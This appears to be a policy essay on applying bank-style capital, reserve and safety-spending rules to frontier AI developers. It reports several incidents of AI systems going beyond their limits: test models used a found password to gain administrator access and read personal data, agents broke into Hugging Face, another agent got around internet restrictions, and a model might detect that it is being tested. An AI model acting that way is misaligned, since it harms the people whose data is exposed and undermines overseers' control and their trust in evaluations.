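The flat charge also makes safe, low-earning assets expensive to hold. Suppose a bank can make a profit of 0.01 a year by financing 10 of government bonds for a client. Under the risk-based rule, it needs no capital for this. If the leverage ratio binds, it needs 0.30, and its return on that capital is only 3.3 percent. A bank whose shareholders expect 10 percent will turn the client away.

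American regulators gave this as their reason for relaxing the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio, a stricter version for the country's largest banks. It had required capital of 5 percent of total exposure for the whole banking group. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Banking Agencies Finalize the eSLR Rule, With Some Adjustments* (2025) explains that the insured banks inside each group needed 6 percent to count as well capitalised. A 6 percent leverage requirement calls for more capital than an 8.5 percent risk-based requirement at any bank whose average risk weight is below about 71 percent. The largest banks face higher risk-based requirements, which lowers that figure somewhat, but a bank with large holdings of government debt could still easily fall below it.

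The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards* (2025) announced the change that November. Each group now needs 3 percent plus half of a surcharge that reflects its importance to the financial system. The insured banks need the same, up to a maximum of 4 percent. In an accompanying memo, Federal Reserve staff wrote that the ratio should generally serve as a backstop and not as a regularly binding constraint. Government bonds and deposits at the central bank still count in full.

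The change reduced the groups' Tier 1 requirements by less than 2 percent overall, but some of their insured banks' requirements fell by 28 percent, according to American Banker's *Regulators finalize revised leverage rule for big banks*. Regulators said restrictions on the parent companies would generally prevent the groups from paying the released capital to outside shareholders, according to Reg Report's *Banking agencies ease leverage capital requirements for largest banks* (2025). The groups can still use it elsewhere in their business, so the insured banks may end up with less capital of their own.

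A bank can also shrink temporarily to report a higher leverage ratio. Suppose it has 3 of capital and 110 of exposure, a ratio of 2.7 percent. If it lets 10 of overnight loans lapse on the last day of the quarter, it can report 3.0 percent and make the loans again the next morning. Haldane and Madouros recount that from 1869 American regulators tried to prevent this by asking national banks for their accounts on surprise dates. In 2018 the Basel Committee warned banks against the practice after disturbances in money markets around quarter-ends. Averaging exposure over the quarter makes it less useful, because a one-day dip then hardly changes the ratio.

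### The output floor at the end of 2026

None of the three main jurisdictions applied the full 72.5 percent output floor at the end of 2026. The European Union introduced the floor in 2025 at 50 percent, raised it to 55 percent in 2026, and plans to reach 72.5 percent in 2030. At 55 percent, the floor would raise the example bank's requirement from 1.70 to only 2.06. Britain plans to introduce its version in January 2027 and also reach the full level in 2030.

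The United States has had a stricter arrangement for its largest banks. They calculate their requirements under both the standardised approach and their own models, and must meet the higher of the two, as Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration* explains. This amounts to a floor of 100 percent, because a bank's models can't reduce its requirement below the standardised figure.

In March 2026, American regulators proposed to replace this double calculation with a single new approach for banks with at least 700 billion dollars of assets (Orrick 2026). Banks could no longer use internal models for credit risk or for operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, lawsuits and failed systems. They could still use them for trading risk, where no output floor would apply (Mondaq, *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*). So the proposal would remove the kind of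 model that understated defaults in Germany but keep the kind that JPMorgan got wrong in 2012.

These rules were not yet final on 1 December 2026. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that day she expected to finish them soon but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

### What makes a backstop work

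A backstop has to use a measure that the regulated company cannot easily manipulate. Total exposure is fairly hard to manipulate because it comes mostly from audited accounts, and a bank usually has to sell assets or lend less to reduce it. Capital is easier to overstate. Mariathasan and Merrouche cite research by Harry Huizinga and Luc Laeven that found American banks overvalued assets linked to property during the crisis. Suppose the example bank has 3 of capital and delays writing off 1 of bad company loans. It reports a leverage ratio of 3.0 percent, but it really has 2 of capital against 99 of assets, or 2.0 percent.

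The same delay inflates the risk-based ratio, since both ratios use the same figure for capital. A backstop adds little protection against mistakes it shares with the main rule. The two ratios complement each other because they measure assets differently. A low default estimate reduces risk-weighted assets but not total exposure. Switching from government bonds to company loans increases risk-weighted assets and leaves total exposure unchanged. To evade both ratios, a bank would have to buy risky assets and understate their risk.

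The output floor limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models, but it repeats any error in the standard weights. European rules gave Greek government bonds a weight of zero until Greece restructured its debt in 2012 and private investors lost more than half of the bonds' face value. A bank needed no risk-based capital for these bonds, with or without an output floor. A 3 percent leverage ratio would have required some capital, though far too little to cover a loss of that size.

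A regulator has to set the backstop so that it binds only sometimes. The example bank's average risk weight is 44 percent under the standard weights. With a leverage ratio of 3 percent, the average can fall to 35.3 percent before the backstop binds, which leaves some room for a safer portfolio or a more accurate model. With a ratio of 4 percent, the backstop would bind from the start, and the bank would have all the incentives of a flat charge. With a ratio of 2 percent, models could lower the average to 23.5 percent before the backstop had any effect. To choose between these levels, a bank regulator needs to know how much average risk weights differ between honest banks, and it can consult decades of bank accounts. A regulator of AI developers that used training compute as its crude measure would have much less evidence.

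## A financial reserve weighted by model risk

In July 2026 Peter Chatwell, a former investment bank trader who now works on explainable AI, proposed a scheme for frontier developers that closely follows the Basel rules. Each developer would keep a reserve equal to a percentage of its token revenue, which is what customers pay for the text and code its models process and produce, measured in tokens (fragments of words). The percentage would be higher for more capable models and lower where somebody could verify more of what the model does.

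Chatwell compares AI companies to bank trading desks before 2008, when risk managers had less say over what traders did. An AI company's alignment researchers, who try to make models do what people intend, have a similar role to the risk managers, but the company pays them partly in its own shares. If the company had to hold more money in reserve for riskier models, alignment work would save it money. Independent researchers would measure the risk or check the measurements.

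### What a change of tier is worth

The table applies Chatwell's illustrative percentages to a developer with 60 billion dollars of token revenue a year.

| Tier | Kind of model | Share of token revenue | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | Restricted to one domain, with more than 80 percent of outputs formally verified | 1–3% | $0.6–1.8bn |
| Middle | General model that has passed standard evaluations and attacks by outside testers | 5–10% | $3–6bn |
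| Top | Highly capable and autonomous, with reasoning that nobody can verify | 20–35% or more | $12–21bn or more |

The largest developers are about this size. According to a Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), OpenAI told investors in October that its annualised revenue had reached 50 billion dollars and would reach 70 billion by year-end. Zvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at 16.8 billion, or about 67 billion a year.

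The example developer could release between 6 and 18 billion dollars by moving from the top tier to the middle one. The midpoints of the two ranges differ by 12 billion, a cut of 73 percent. The German banks' low default estimates reduced the capital required for a typical borrower by at most 17.5 percent, so the developer would have a much stronger reason to seek a favourable assessment.

An assessor could also defend placing today's leading models in either the middle or the top tier. They fit the middle tier because they have passed standard evaluations and withstood outside attacks, but they also fit the top tier because they can work autonomously and nobody can fully verify their reasoning. Passing the evaluations may also be weak evidence of safety. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors of a "significant limitation"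 in its ability to assess safety, because a model might detect that it was being tested. A minimum reserve that applies regardless of tier would limit how much a developer gains from a lenient classification.

The developer still owns the 12 billion dollars it locks away, so the yearly cost is much smaller. Suppose the reserve earns 4 percent in government bonds while the company's investors expect 10 percent. Being in the top tier then costs an extra 720 million dollars a year, about four and a half days of sales. A developer would gladly pay that if skipping the work needed for the middle tier let it release a model a month earlier.

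Chatwell expects the charge to take effect through the stock market, because investors would mark down a company whose reserve reduced its future earnings. If investors require a 10 percent return, a permanent cost of 720 million a year lowers a company's value by 7.2 billion. Anthropic's market value was about 1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, in November 2026, so a company of that value would be marked down by roughly half a percent. The cost would be higher if the developer could otherwise have spent the reserve on computing power that earned far more than 10 percent. It would also be much higher if the developer had to pay in the percentage every year instead of keeping a standing reserve. In that case, a developer in the top tier would have set aside between 60 and 105 billion after five years at the same revenue.

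Chatwell also thinks the reserve for an opaque model would grow faster than the model's revenue. But a reserve set at a fixed percentage of revenue grows only as fast as revenue, so to get the result he wants, a regulator would have to raise the percentage as models became more capable.

### Revenue as the measure of risk

Basel II included a charge of this kind. Its simplest method for covering operational losses, such as those from fraud, required a bank to hold capital equal to 15 percent of its gross income. The Basel Committee later observed that these requirements had stayed level or fallen around the financial crisis, when such losses became more frequent and more severe. Banks were earning less, and the formula used income as its measure of risk.

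A reserve proportional to revenue shrinks when a developer cuts its prices, even though the model can do as much damage as before. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5, partly through a lower price. If customers pay 40 percent less for the same work, the reserve for that work also falls by 40 percent, and a developer that gives a model away needs no reserve for it.

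The most dangerous models may also have the fewest customers. In November 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that one of them, Mythos 5.2, is available only to vetted organisations working on cybersecurity and biomedical research. Suppose the example developer earns 1 billion dollars from a restricted model in the top tier and 59 billion from a general model in the middle tier. At the 35 percent rate, the restricted model would add at most 350 million to the reserve, while the general model would add about 3 to 6 billion. Restricting access reduces the risk of misuse, but the reserve would be just as small if the vetting were careless.

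Models that a company uses only internally bring in no token revenue. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware calculates that at most 27 percent of it went to serving customers. Most of the rest went to training, research and running Claude internally.

Some of the most serious known incidents happened during internal testing. Anthropic's public prospectus describes four models that reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests because an error had left the test environment connected to the internet. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that one of them, an early version working on an impossible task, found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organisation's system, changed settings and accessed someone's personal data. No customer was paying for this work, so Chatwell's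 formula would have required no reserve for it.

Chatwell suggests regulators could instead charge companies for harm done by the AI they use, which would push developers to compete on alignment as well as price and intelligence. This approach would also leave internal use uncovered.

### Locked cash or shareholders' money

Chatwell describes banks as placing capital at the central bank in case a risk goes wrong. This confuses capital with cash, a common mistake, and a regulator would have to decide which one a developer needed.

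If the requirement were for capital in the banking sense, Anthropic's recorded losses would have counted against it even though investors were eager to fund it. By mid-2026 its accounts showed accumulated losses of 132.9 billion dollars. According to Zvi, 113.2 billion of this came from revaluing convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares, and related liabilities. As the shares became more valuable, Anthropic owed the noteholders more on paper and recorded a loss.

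If the requirement were only to own enough cash, Anthropic would have met it without changing anything. At 35 percent of its later annualised revenue, the reserve would be about 23.5 billion dollars. At the end of June, Anthropic had 112.4 billion dollars in cash and 19.3 billion in short-term investments.

Chatwell's scheme therefore makes most sense as a locked account that would keep money available after an accident. It would add little to what the owners of a company as rich as Anthropic stand to lose, since a court could already make the company pay 23.5 billion in damages. It would matter more for a developer that would otherwise have little money left to pay damages.

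### Minimum assets or compulsory insurance

In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) returns to the judgment-proof problem to examine this kind of requirement. He models people who decide whether to take part in a dangerous activity and, if so, how careful to be. People with few assets take too little care and are too willing to take part. The state can see people's assets but not how careful they are or how much they gain from the activity.

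A minimum asset requirement helps by keeping out the poorest participants, who would be the least careful, but it does not make the others more careful. Shavell finds that some minimum is worthwhile if the average person's gain from the activity is smaller than the expected harm they would cause if they took no care. The best minimum is always lower than the full harm, because every increase also shuts out some people who ought to take part.

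In one of his examples, an activity has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 100, whatever anyone does to prevent it, so the expected harm is 10. Two thirds of people would gain 5 from the activity and should stay out, while the other third would gain 15 and should take part. Somebody with assets of 40 expects to pay only 4 in damages, so they would take part even for a gain of 5. Requiring assets of at least 50 solves this, because anyone who meets the requirement expects to pay at least 5. But it excludes a person with assets of 30 who would gain 15, even though their taking part would make society better off by 5.

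Compulsory insurance for the full 100 would work better here. The premium would be 10, so people who would gain only 5 would stay out, and anyone with at least 10 could afford to take part.

A minimum asset requirement can be better than required insurance when insurers cannot observe how careful their customers are. In another of Shavell's examples, a precaution costing 2.49 reduces the chance of a harm of 100 from 15 to 10 percent. Someone with assets of 50 saves 2.50 in expected damages by taking the precaution, so they take it. If they have to buy insurance, the premium comes out of their 50 and leaves them with less to lose. The precaution then saves them less than it costs, so they stop taking it. If the insurer could observe the precaution, it could charge less to people who took it, and insurance would be better than a minimum asset requirement.

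Unlike Shavell's individuals, a company can often borrow against its expected profits to pay a premium, and it can raise money to meet an asset requirement. A stricter minimum therefore excludes fewer useful companies than individuals, and Shavell concludes that the best minimum would be higher for companies. The largest AI developers have little trouble raising money. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share sale and private placements in November raised more than 107 billion dollars in total. A requirement of a few billion dollars would instead exclude university groups, non-profit laboratories and young companies, including those whose models are useful and fairly safe.

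Chatwell's reserve would hardly exclude anyone, because it shrinks with revenue. A startup with $10 million of token revenue and a model in the top tier would need a reserve of only $2 million to $3.5 million. That avoids the harm Shavell worried about, but it also gives up the main benefit of an asset requirement, because a startup with a dangerous model and almost no money could still take part. To keep such a company out, the minimum reserve would have to depend on how much damage the model could do. A regulator could exempt models in the lower tiers so that small developers of safe models would not have to meet the minimum.

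Later work strengthens the case for exclusion in some circumstances. Shavell assumed that care changes the probability of an accident. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, assumed instead that it changes the size of the harm, and found that a complete ban on people who could not pay in full might be best. A developer that gives a model to millions of users affects both the probability and the size of any harm.

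Shavell also argues that financial requirements tend to be undesirable when the victims are a company's own customers. Customers who understand the danger will pay less for a risky product, which already gives the company a reason to make it safer. The case for a reserve is therefore strongest for harm to people who never chose to use the model, such as the victims of a cyberattack.

### Harm that nobody can pay for

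One reader of Chatwell's proposal objected that regulators impose capital rules on banks because banks pose direct financial risks, whereas people who worry about misaligned AI mostly fear extinction. An opinion article published by Common Dreams before Anthropic's share sale applies the objection to financial remedies in general. The article argues that insurance, bonds, capital requirements and compensation funds all depend on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards, which nobody could do after a catastrophe that kills everyone. It calls instead for licences, independent tests before release and a legal power to stop development.

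Chatwell agreed that the non-financial risks matter more, but replied that the financial cost is tangible, that policymakers can control it, and that it is probably their only lever. That last claim is too strong, since governments already license aircraft, medicines and nuclear power stations. But Chatwell could appeal to deterrence instead.

That deterrence would have to come almost entirely from the yearly cost of locking the money up, which works like a tax on models that nobody can verify. The threat of losing the reserve adds nothing, because if AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to claim it, and the developer's owners would lose everything whether or not they had set money aside. In the example, the yearly cost was 720 million dollars, which seems far too little to hold back a company with 60 billion dollars in revenue.

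A reserve is more useful for disasters that victims survive and that leave courts working. It could pay most of the damages from a cyberattack that cost $20 billion, if the developer were legally liable and victims were allowed to draw on the reserve. Money could also help before any disaster by paying a developer's bills while it stopped work on a dangerous model.

### Paying for a halt

Anthropic made a promise of this kind in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks. It committed to managing its finances so that it could support a pause in training if one proved necessary, but it didn't specify an amount. The company was worth about $4 billion at the time, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on the policy's history.

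Anthropic has since withdrawn the commitment the money was meant to support. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy required Anthropic to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped this unconditional promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, begins with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Zvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down unless its rivals do too.

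Meanwhile the company was taking on enormous fixed costs. In September 2026 Reuters saw a confidential draft of the prospectus, in which Anthropic expected to spend at least 518 billion dollars on computing over a decade. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* gives the main terms:

| Partner | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2bn | Equipment leases, largely non-cancellable |
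| Google | at least $111.1bn | Payable regardless of usage, to July 2033 |
| Amazon | $110bn | Payable regardless of usage, to April 2036 |
| xAI | up to $84.5bn | Largely cancellable at 90 days' notice, to 2029 |
| Microsoft | $31.4bn | Non-cancellable unless Microsoft breaches the contract, to May 2033 |
| AMD | more than $20bn | Supply of computing capacity |

The commitments to Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft add up to about $414 billion. This matches Anthropic's statement that it either could not cancel about 80 percent of the total or would have to pay it even if it did not use the computers.

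By 10 November the figure in the public filing had reached $900.9 billion, but it includes payments as late as 2045 and is not directly comparable. Of that total, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) adds that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. If that includes the first year's payments, the average from October 2027 to the end of 2030 is about $117 billion a year.

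Anthropic could still afford a long halt. It had 146.6 billion dollars of cash, short-term investments and unused bank credit at the end of September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, a summary of reporting by Fortune. In November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was selling 956 million shares at 83 dollars each, or 79 billion before fees. That sale and another 26 billion from private placements would bring the total to about 252 billion. Even with no revenue, this would cover its computing commitments for about two and a half years, leaving aside salaries and other costs and assuming the banks did not withdraw their credit.

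In a more likely halt, the company would stop training new models but keep selling its existing ones. At the third quarter's rate, sales of 67 billion a year would nearly cover the 70.7 billion due in the first year. In later years, revenue would have to be about 75% higher to cover the average payment, and the company would have no new models to attract customers. Anthropic tells investors that new releases drive usage and revenue.

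The Common Dreams article argues that the non-cancellable contracts give Anthropic a powerful incentive not to pause, and that the company should disclose whether the contracts would allow a safety pause without penalty. The incentive is real but indirect. Anthropic owes the fixed payments whether or not it pauses, so they don't add to the cost of a pause, but they limit how much money it would save. The agreement with xAI is an exception. The public filing, which calls the company SpaceXAI, puts the payments at about 3.1 billion dollars a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If the 90-day notice period still applies, a halt longer than three months could save most of that.

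One of the Broadcom agreements does penalise lost revenue. Anthropic may cover some of its lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes at 9 percent interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 percent and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85 percent of the market price. A pause that reduced sales enough to trigger the higher rate could add about $1.7 billion a year in interest if the full amount had been issued.

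Developers paused some of their work in 2026, though no rule required them to hold a reserve. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks. Its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the month before. In September it paused further training of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on internet access. NDTV reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next flagship model by more than a month while it improved its defences against theft. Anthropic also suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning after its models had reached outside systems.

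These were partial pauses, and both companies kept selling their existing models. Anthropic had plenty of cash, but it warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. A reserve would not remove that risk. A reserve would help more if a government ordered every developer to stop, because no company would fall behind the others and a weaker one could not argue that the halt would bankrupt it.

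A regulator could size such a reserve from a developer's contracts and accounts, without estimating how dangerous its models are. Anthropic's commitments for the coming year average 5.9 billion dollars a month, and its recent sales are about 5.6 billion a month. If sales fell by half during a halt, the company would be short by 3.1 billion a month before salaries, or about 18.5 billion over six months. That is within Chatwell's range for the top tier. But a serious accident is the most likely reason for a halt, and a developer that spent the 18.5 billion on leases and salaries would no longer have it to compensate the victims.

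## A required share of spending on safety

A government could make developers spend a minimum share of their research budgets on safety instead of making them lock money away. The best-known figure is one third. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to put at least that share of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use.

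Their main reason was that safety problems differ from capability problems. A company can often make a model more capable by training a bigger one with more computing power, but they argued that this would not make it honest or show anyone how it reaches its decisions. Those problems need separate research, and they cited estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications dealt with safety. They also thought that preparing too late would do far more harm than preparing too early. They described the one-third figure as comparable to spending on capabilities, but gave no calculation behind it.

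If a developer had an annual research budget of $10 billion, a rule requiring it to spend a third on safety would commit about $3.3 billion a year. If an accident still happened, that money would already have been spent on salaries and computing, so the victims could not claim any of it. The closest equivalent at a bank is spending on credit checks and risk managers, which makes losses less likely but does not absorb them.

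A spending rule does have one advantage over capital, because it requires the precaution directly instead of relying on the owners' fear of losing their money. If the research works, the rule could therefore help even with disasters that would leave nobody to pay for the damage.

A required share of spending on safety would also make growth more expensive, as a capital requirement does. If a third of research spending had to go to safety, every extra $2 of capability research would require another $1 of safety research. But the required share would be the same for a harmless model as for a dangerous one.

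### Why developers underspend

The economic case for a minimum is that safety research also helps a developer's rivals. Suppose three developers could all use a new method for detecting deception in models. The method would cost 100 million dollars to develop and would save each of them 50 million in expected losses. Together they would save 150 million, but a developer that paid for the method alone would spend 50 million more than it saved, so none of them develops it.

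Trout adds that much of the cost of safety research is fixed and comes upfront, which also discourages developers from paying for it.

A spending rule corrects how much research a developer does more reliably than which projects it chooses. Suppose the developer must now spend 100 million on safety and can fund either the detection method or work to make its own product more reliable, which would earn it 90 million and benefit nobody else. The developer would choose the work on its own product because it would lose only 10 million, even though the detection method is worth 60 million more to the industry.

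### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Less than a year later, it disbanded the team, which had about 25 members.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI's leaders set its computing budget every quarter and repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions, but Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said publicly that it had sometimes struggled for compute. A New Yorker investigation later put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, according to a summary in daily.dev's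 *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until the last year. And because the promise covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, the promised share of total compute would shrink as the company grew, falling to 2 percent if capacity increased tenfold.

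In August 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the commitment as at least 20 percent of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company", in a post quoted in Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*. The new wording no longer limited the promise to compute secured by a certain date, which could make it larger. But it also let OpenAI count any kind of safety work by any team, which would make the promise much easier to keep.

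### What developers spend now

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, Anthropic proposed that developers regularly disclose how they divide their computing power. By Anthropic's published figure, which Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, safety took about 6 percent of the compute the company used for AI research in one week of July. Anthropic called this conservative because it had counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally.

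Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73 percent of its 8.9 billion dollars of computing did not serve customers. If all of that was for research and the July week was typical, Anthropic spent roughly 390 million dollars on computing for safety in those six months. A third of the research computing would have been about 2.2 billion dollars. The 390 million excludes salaries, and some of the computing that did not serve customers was for internal use other than research.

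Estimates based on staff are also low. The business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3 percent of the companies' more than 11,000 employees. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that all of them except xAI, which didn't reply, said the estimates were too low, but none offered a better number. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams. That may well be true, but counting staff on that basis would let a company include almost anyone.

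Publications are easier to count than spending, but they are a weaker measure of a developer's safety effort. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke had an AI model judge from their titles which of 378 posts and papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were about safety. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. One reader pointed out that the count had missed a separate website where Anthropic publishes much of its safety work. Another objected that developers seldom publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so nobody can work out safety's share of all their research from their publications.

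### From 10 to 30 percent by relabelling

Suppose the developer with the 10 billion dollar research budget spends 1 billion on alignment research, tests for dangerous capabilities and monitoring of its models. A new law requires 30 percent. The developer's accountants go through the other 9 billion and find this:

| Work | Cost | Reason for calling it safety | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing safety research | $1.0bn | | 10% |
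| Reliability: fewer false answers and failed tasks | $0.8bn | Unreliable models can cause accidents | 18% |
| Security: protecting models and customer data | $0.7bn | A thief could misuse a stolen model | 25% |
| Product quality: tone, bias and unwanted refusals | $0.5bn | Models should treat users fairly | 30% |

The developer now complies without having changed what any of its researchers do. If it had kept its other research at 9 billion and reached 30 percent by funding new safety work, it would have had to spend nearly 2.9 billion more. It could even reach one third by moving another billion dollars of model training from the research budget to the cost of running its products, which would leave 3 billion of labeled safety spending in a research budget of 9 billion.

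None of these labels is plainly false. Bengio and colleagues count work on honesty, robustness in new situations and reducing bias toward their proposed one third. A narrower definition of safety would make relabelling harder but would also exclude useful work, such as protecting a dangerous model from theft.

A supervisor who doubts a bank's default estimates can eventually compare them with actual defaults. No similar check exists when a developer labels a reliability project as safety research, because the project may succeed and still do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

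### How health insurers met a spending rule

Since 2011, the Affordable Care Act has required American health insurers to spend at least 80 percent of premiums on medical care and on improving its quality, or 85 percent for plans sold to large employers. This share is called the medical loss ratio. An insurer that spends less must refund the difference to its customers.

Some insurers responded by relabelling costs. In 2010, before the rule took effect, staff of the US Senate's commerce committee reported that WellPoint, one of the largest insurers, had reclassified more than half a billion dollars of administrative costs as medical. Some of that spending may have qualified, because the law also counts spending on efforts to improve care. But in 2022 the federal health department specified that only costs directly related to such efforts could count, after its examiners found insurers including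 overheads such as office space and marketing.

Insurers also spent more on claims. Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019), in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*, compared insurers that had been below the minimum with those already above it. Claims costs rose almost one for one with an insurer's initial shortfall, by about 7 percent in the individual market and 2 percent in the employer market. Legislators had hoped that insurers would reach the ratio by lowering premiums, but premiums did not fall, and insurers reached it mostly through the higher spending on claims.

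The rule can reward higher costs. An insurer that pays 80 in claims may charge 100 and keep 20 for administration and profit. If claims rise to 88 and it can charge 110 despite competition, it may keep 22. A safety ratio would not cap a developer's profits this way, but a developer short of its target could still choose expensive experiments over cheaper ones that would teach it more.

The insurers' rule is also easier to check. Most of the spending an insurer counts goes to doctors and hospitals, who send bills, and its premiums come from customers. An AI developer does both its safety work and its other research inside the company, often with the same people and chips.

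### Publication as a check

*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026 by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, tries to avoid the need to classify research. It would require developers to use a minimum share of their compute for safety research and to publish the results and most of the code. A developer could label capability research as safety, but its competitors would then benefit from work it had paid for. A developer could also meet the requirement by donating compute to independent safety organisations. An auditor can check a donation, as with a hospital bill, because it is a transaction with an outsider.

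If developers had to publish everything, they might keep their best models and methods out of the safety experiments, which would make the results less useful. The group would therefore allow some exceptions, for example for code that reveals a model's design, and let outside auditors approve others. It would set the required share at about 5 percent at first, low enough to do little harm if developers spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it to perhaps 25 percent if the arrangement worked.

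These percentages are shares of a developer's total compute, not just its research compute. On the assumptions used above, Anthropic's 6 percent of research compute was about 4 percent of its total, so the initial minimum would require only slightly more than Anthropic used in that week of July. The later minimum would be far stricter, because the group would combine it with a rule that 70 percent of compute must serve outside customers. Safety would then receive 25 of the remaining 30 percentage points, or more than four fifths of research compute.

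IFP, a think tank in Washington, proposed a different trigger the same month. Once automated AI research passed a threshold for severe risk, the government would give developers incentives to move resources into safety or into wider use of existing models. This would spare developers whose research is less dangerous, but somebody would have to measure the risk first, which a fixed share doesn't require.

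### Dollars, staff or compute

Measuring safety spending in dollars counts both people and machines, but the total depends on prices that a developer can partly choose. Google makes its own AI chips, so the cost of its safety experiments would depend on what one part of the company charged another. Researchers receive much of their pay in shares, so spending on a safety team could rise with the company's market value even if the team stayed the same size.

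Measuring staff numbers avoids those problems, but it counts a new graduate and a leading scientist equally. It also leaves out computing power, which the Superalignment team lacked.

Compute is the easiest of the three to measure from outside. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites research showing that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. But providers cannot easily tell what the training is for. A compute ratio also undervalues work that depends mainly on people. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

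The choice of total matters as much as the unit. In Gan's model, a developer starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. It could meet a one-third rule for research in two ways:

| | Capability research | Safety research | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| Cut capability research | 36.7% | 18.3% | 45% |
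| Cut service to customers | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Safety is a third of research whether the developer cuts capability research or service to customers. Gan considers an 18-month period in which AI goes from fully automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. By his formulas, cutting capability research would lengthen this period by about 1.8 months and make safety knowledge accumulate 46 percent faster than at the start. Cutting service to customers would cause no delay, and safety knowledge would accumulate 62 percent faster than at the start. A developer worried about its rivals would probably choose to serve fewer customers, unless it needed the revenue.

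Whether society is better off taking compute for safety from customers or from capability research depends largely on how much of the compute now used for that research could serve customers once the research is finished. If most of it could, customers lose a lot when the research is delayed, and Gan finds that customers should give up compute first. But Anthropic's accounts suggest that so much of its compute already goes to uses other than serving paying customers that cutting capability research would do less harm.

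In Gan's main scenario, moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early in the period, reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. The 75 percent is a judgment taken from AI Futures Project's example, and Gan assumes how quickly safety research produces results, so the result is not a forecast. He also finds that little is lost by fixing a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless the research also makes models more capable, as much of the work in the relabelling example would.

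### When AI systems do the research

All three units are harder to interpret when AI systems do much of the research. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which nine AI agents worked on an open-ended safety problem, proposing ideas, running tests and sharing findings. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that they closed 97 percent of a measured performance gap in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in a week.

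Under a staff ratio, the developer would get no credit for the agents' work. Under a dollar ratio, the two efforts would count about equally if each researcher cost $500,000 a year, since the researchers' week would then have cost about $19,000. Yet the agents closed four times as much of the gap as the researchers did. The comparison covered only one problem, which had a clear score, and agents may do much worse on safety questions where nobody can easily tell a good answer from a bad one.

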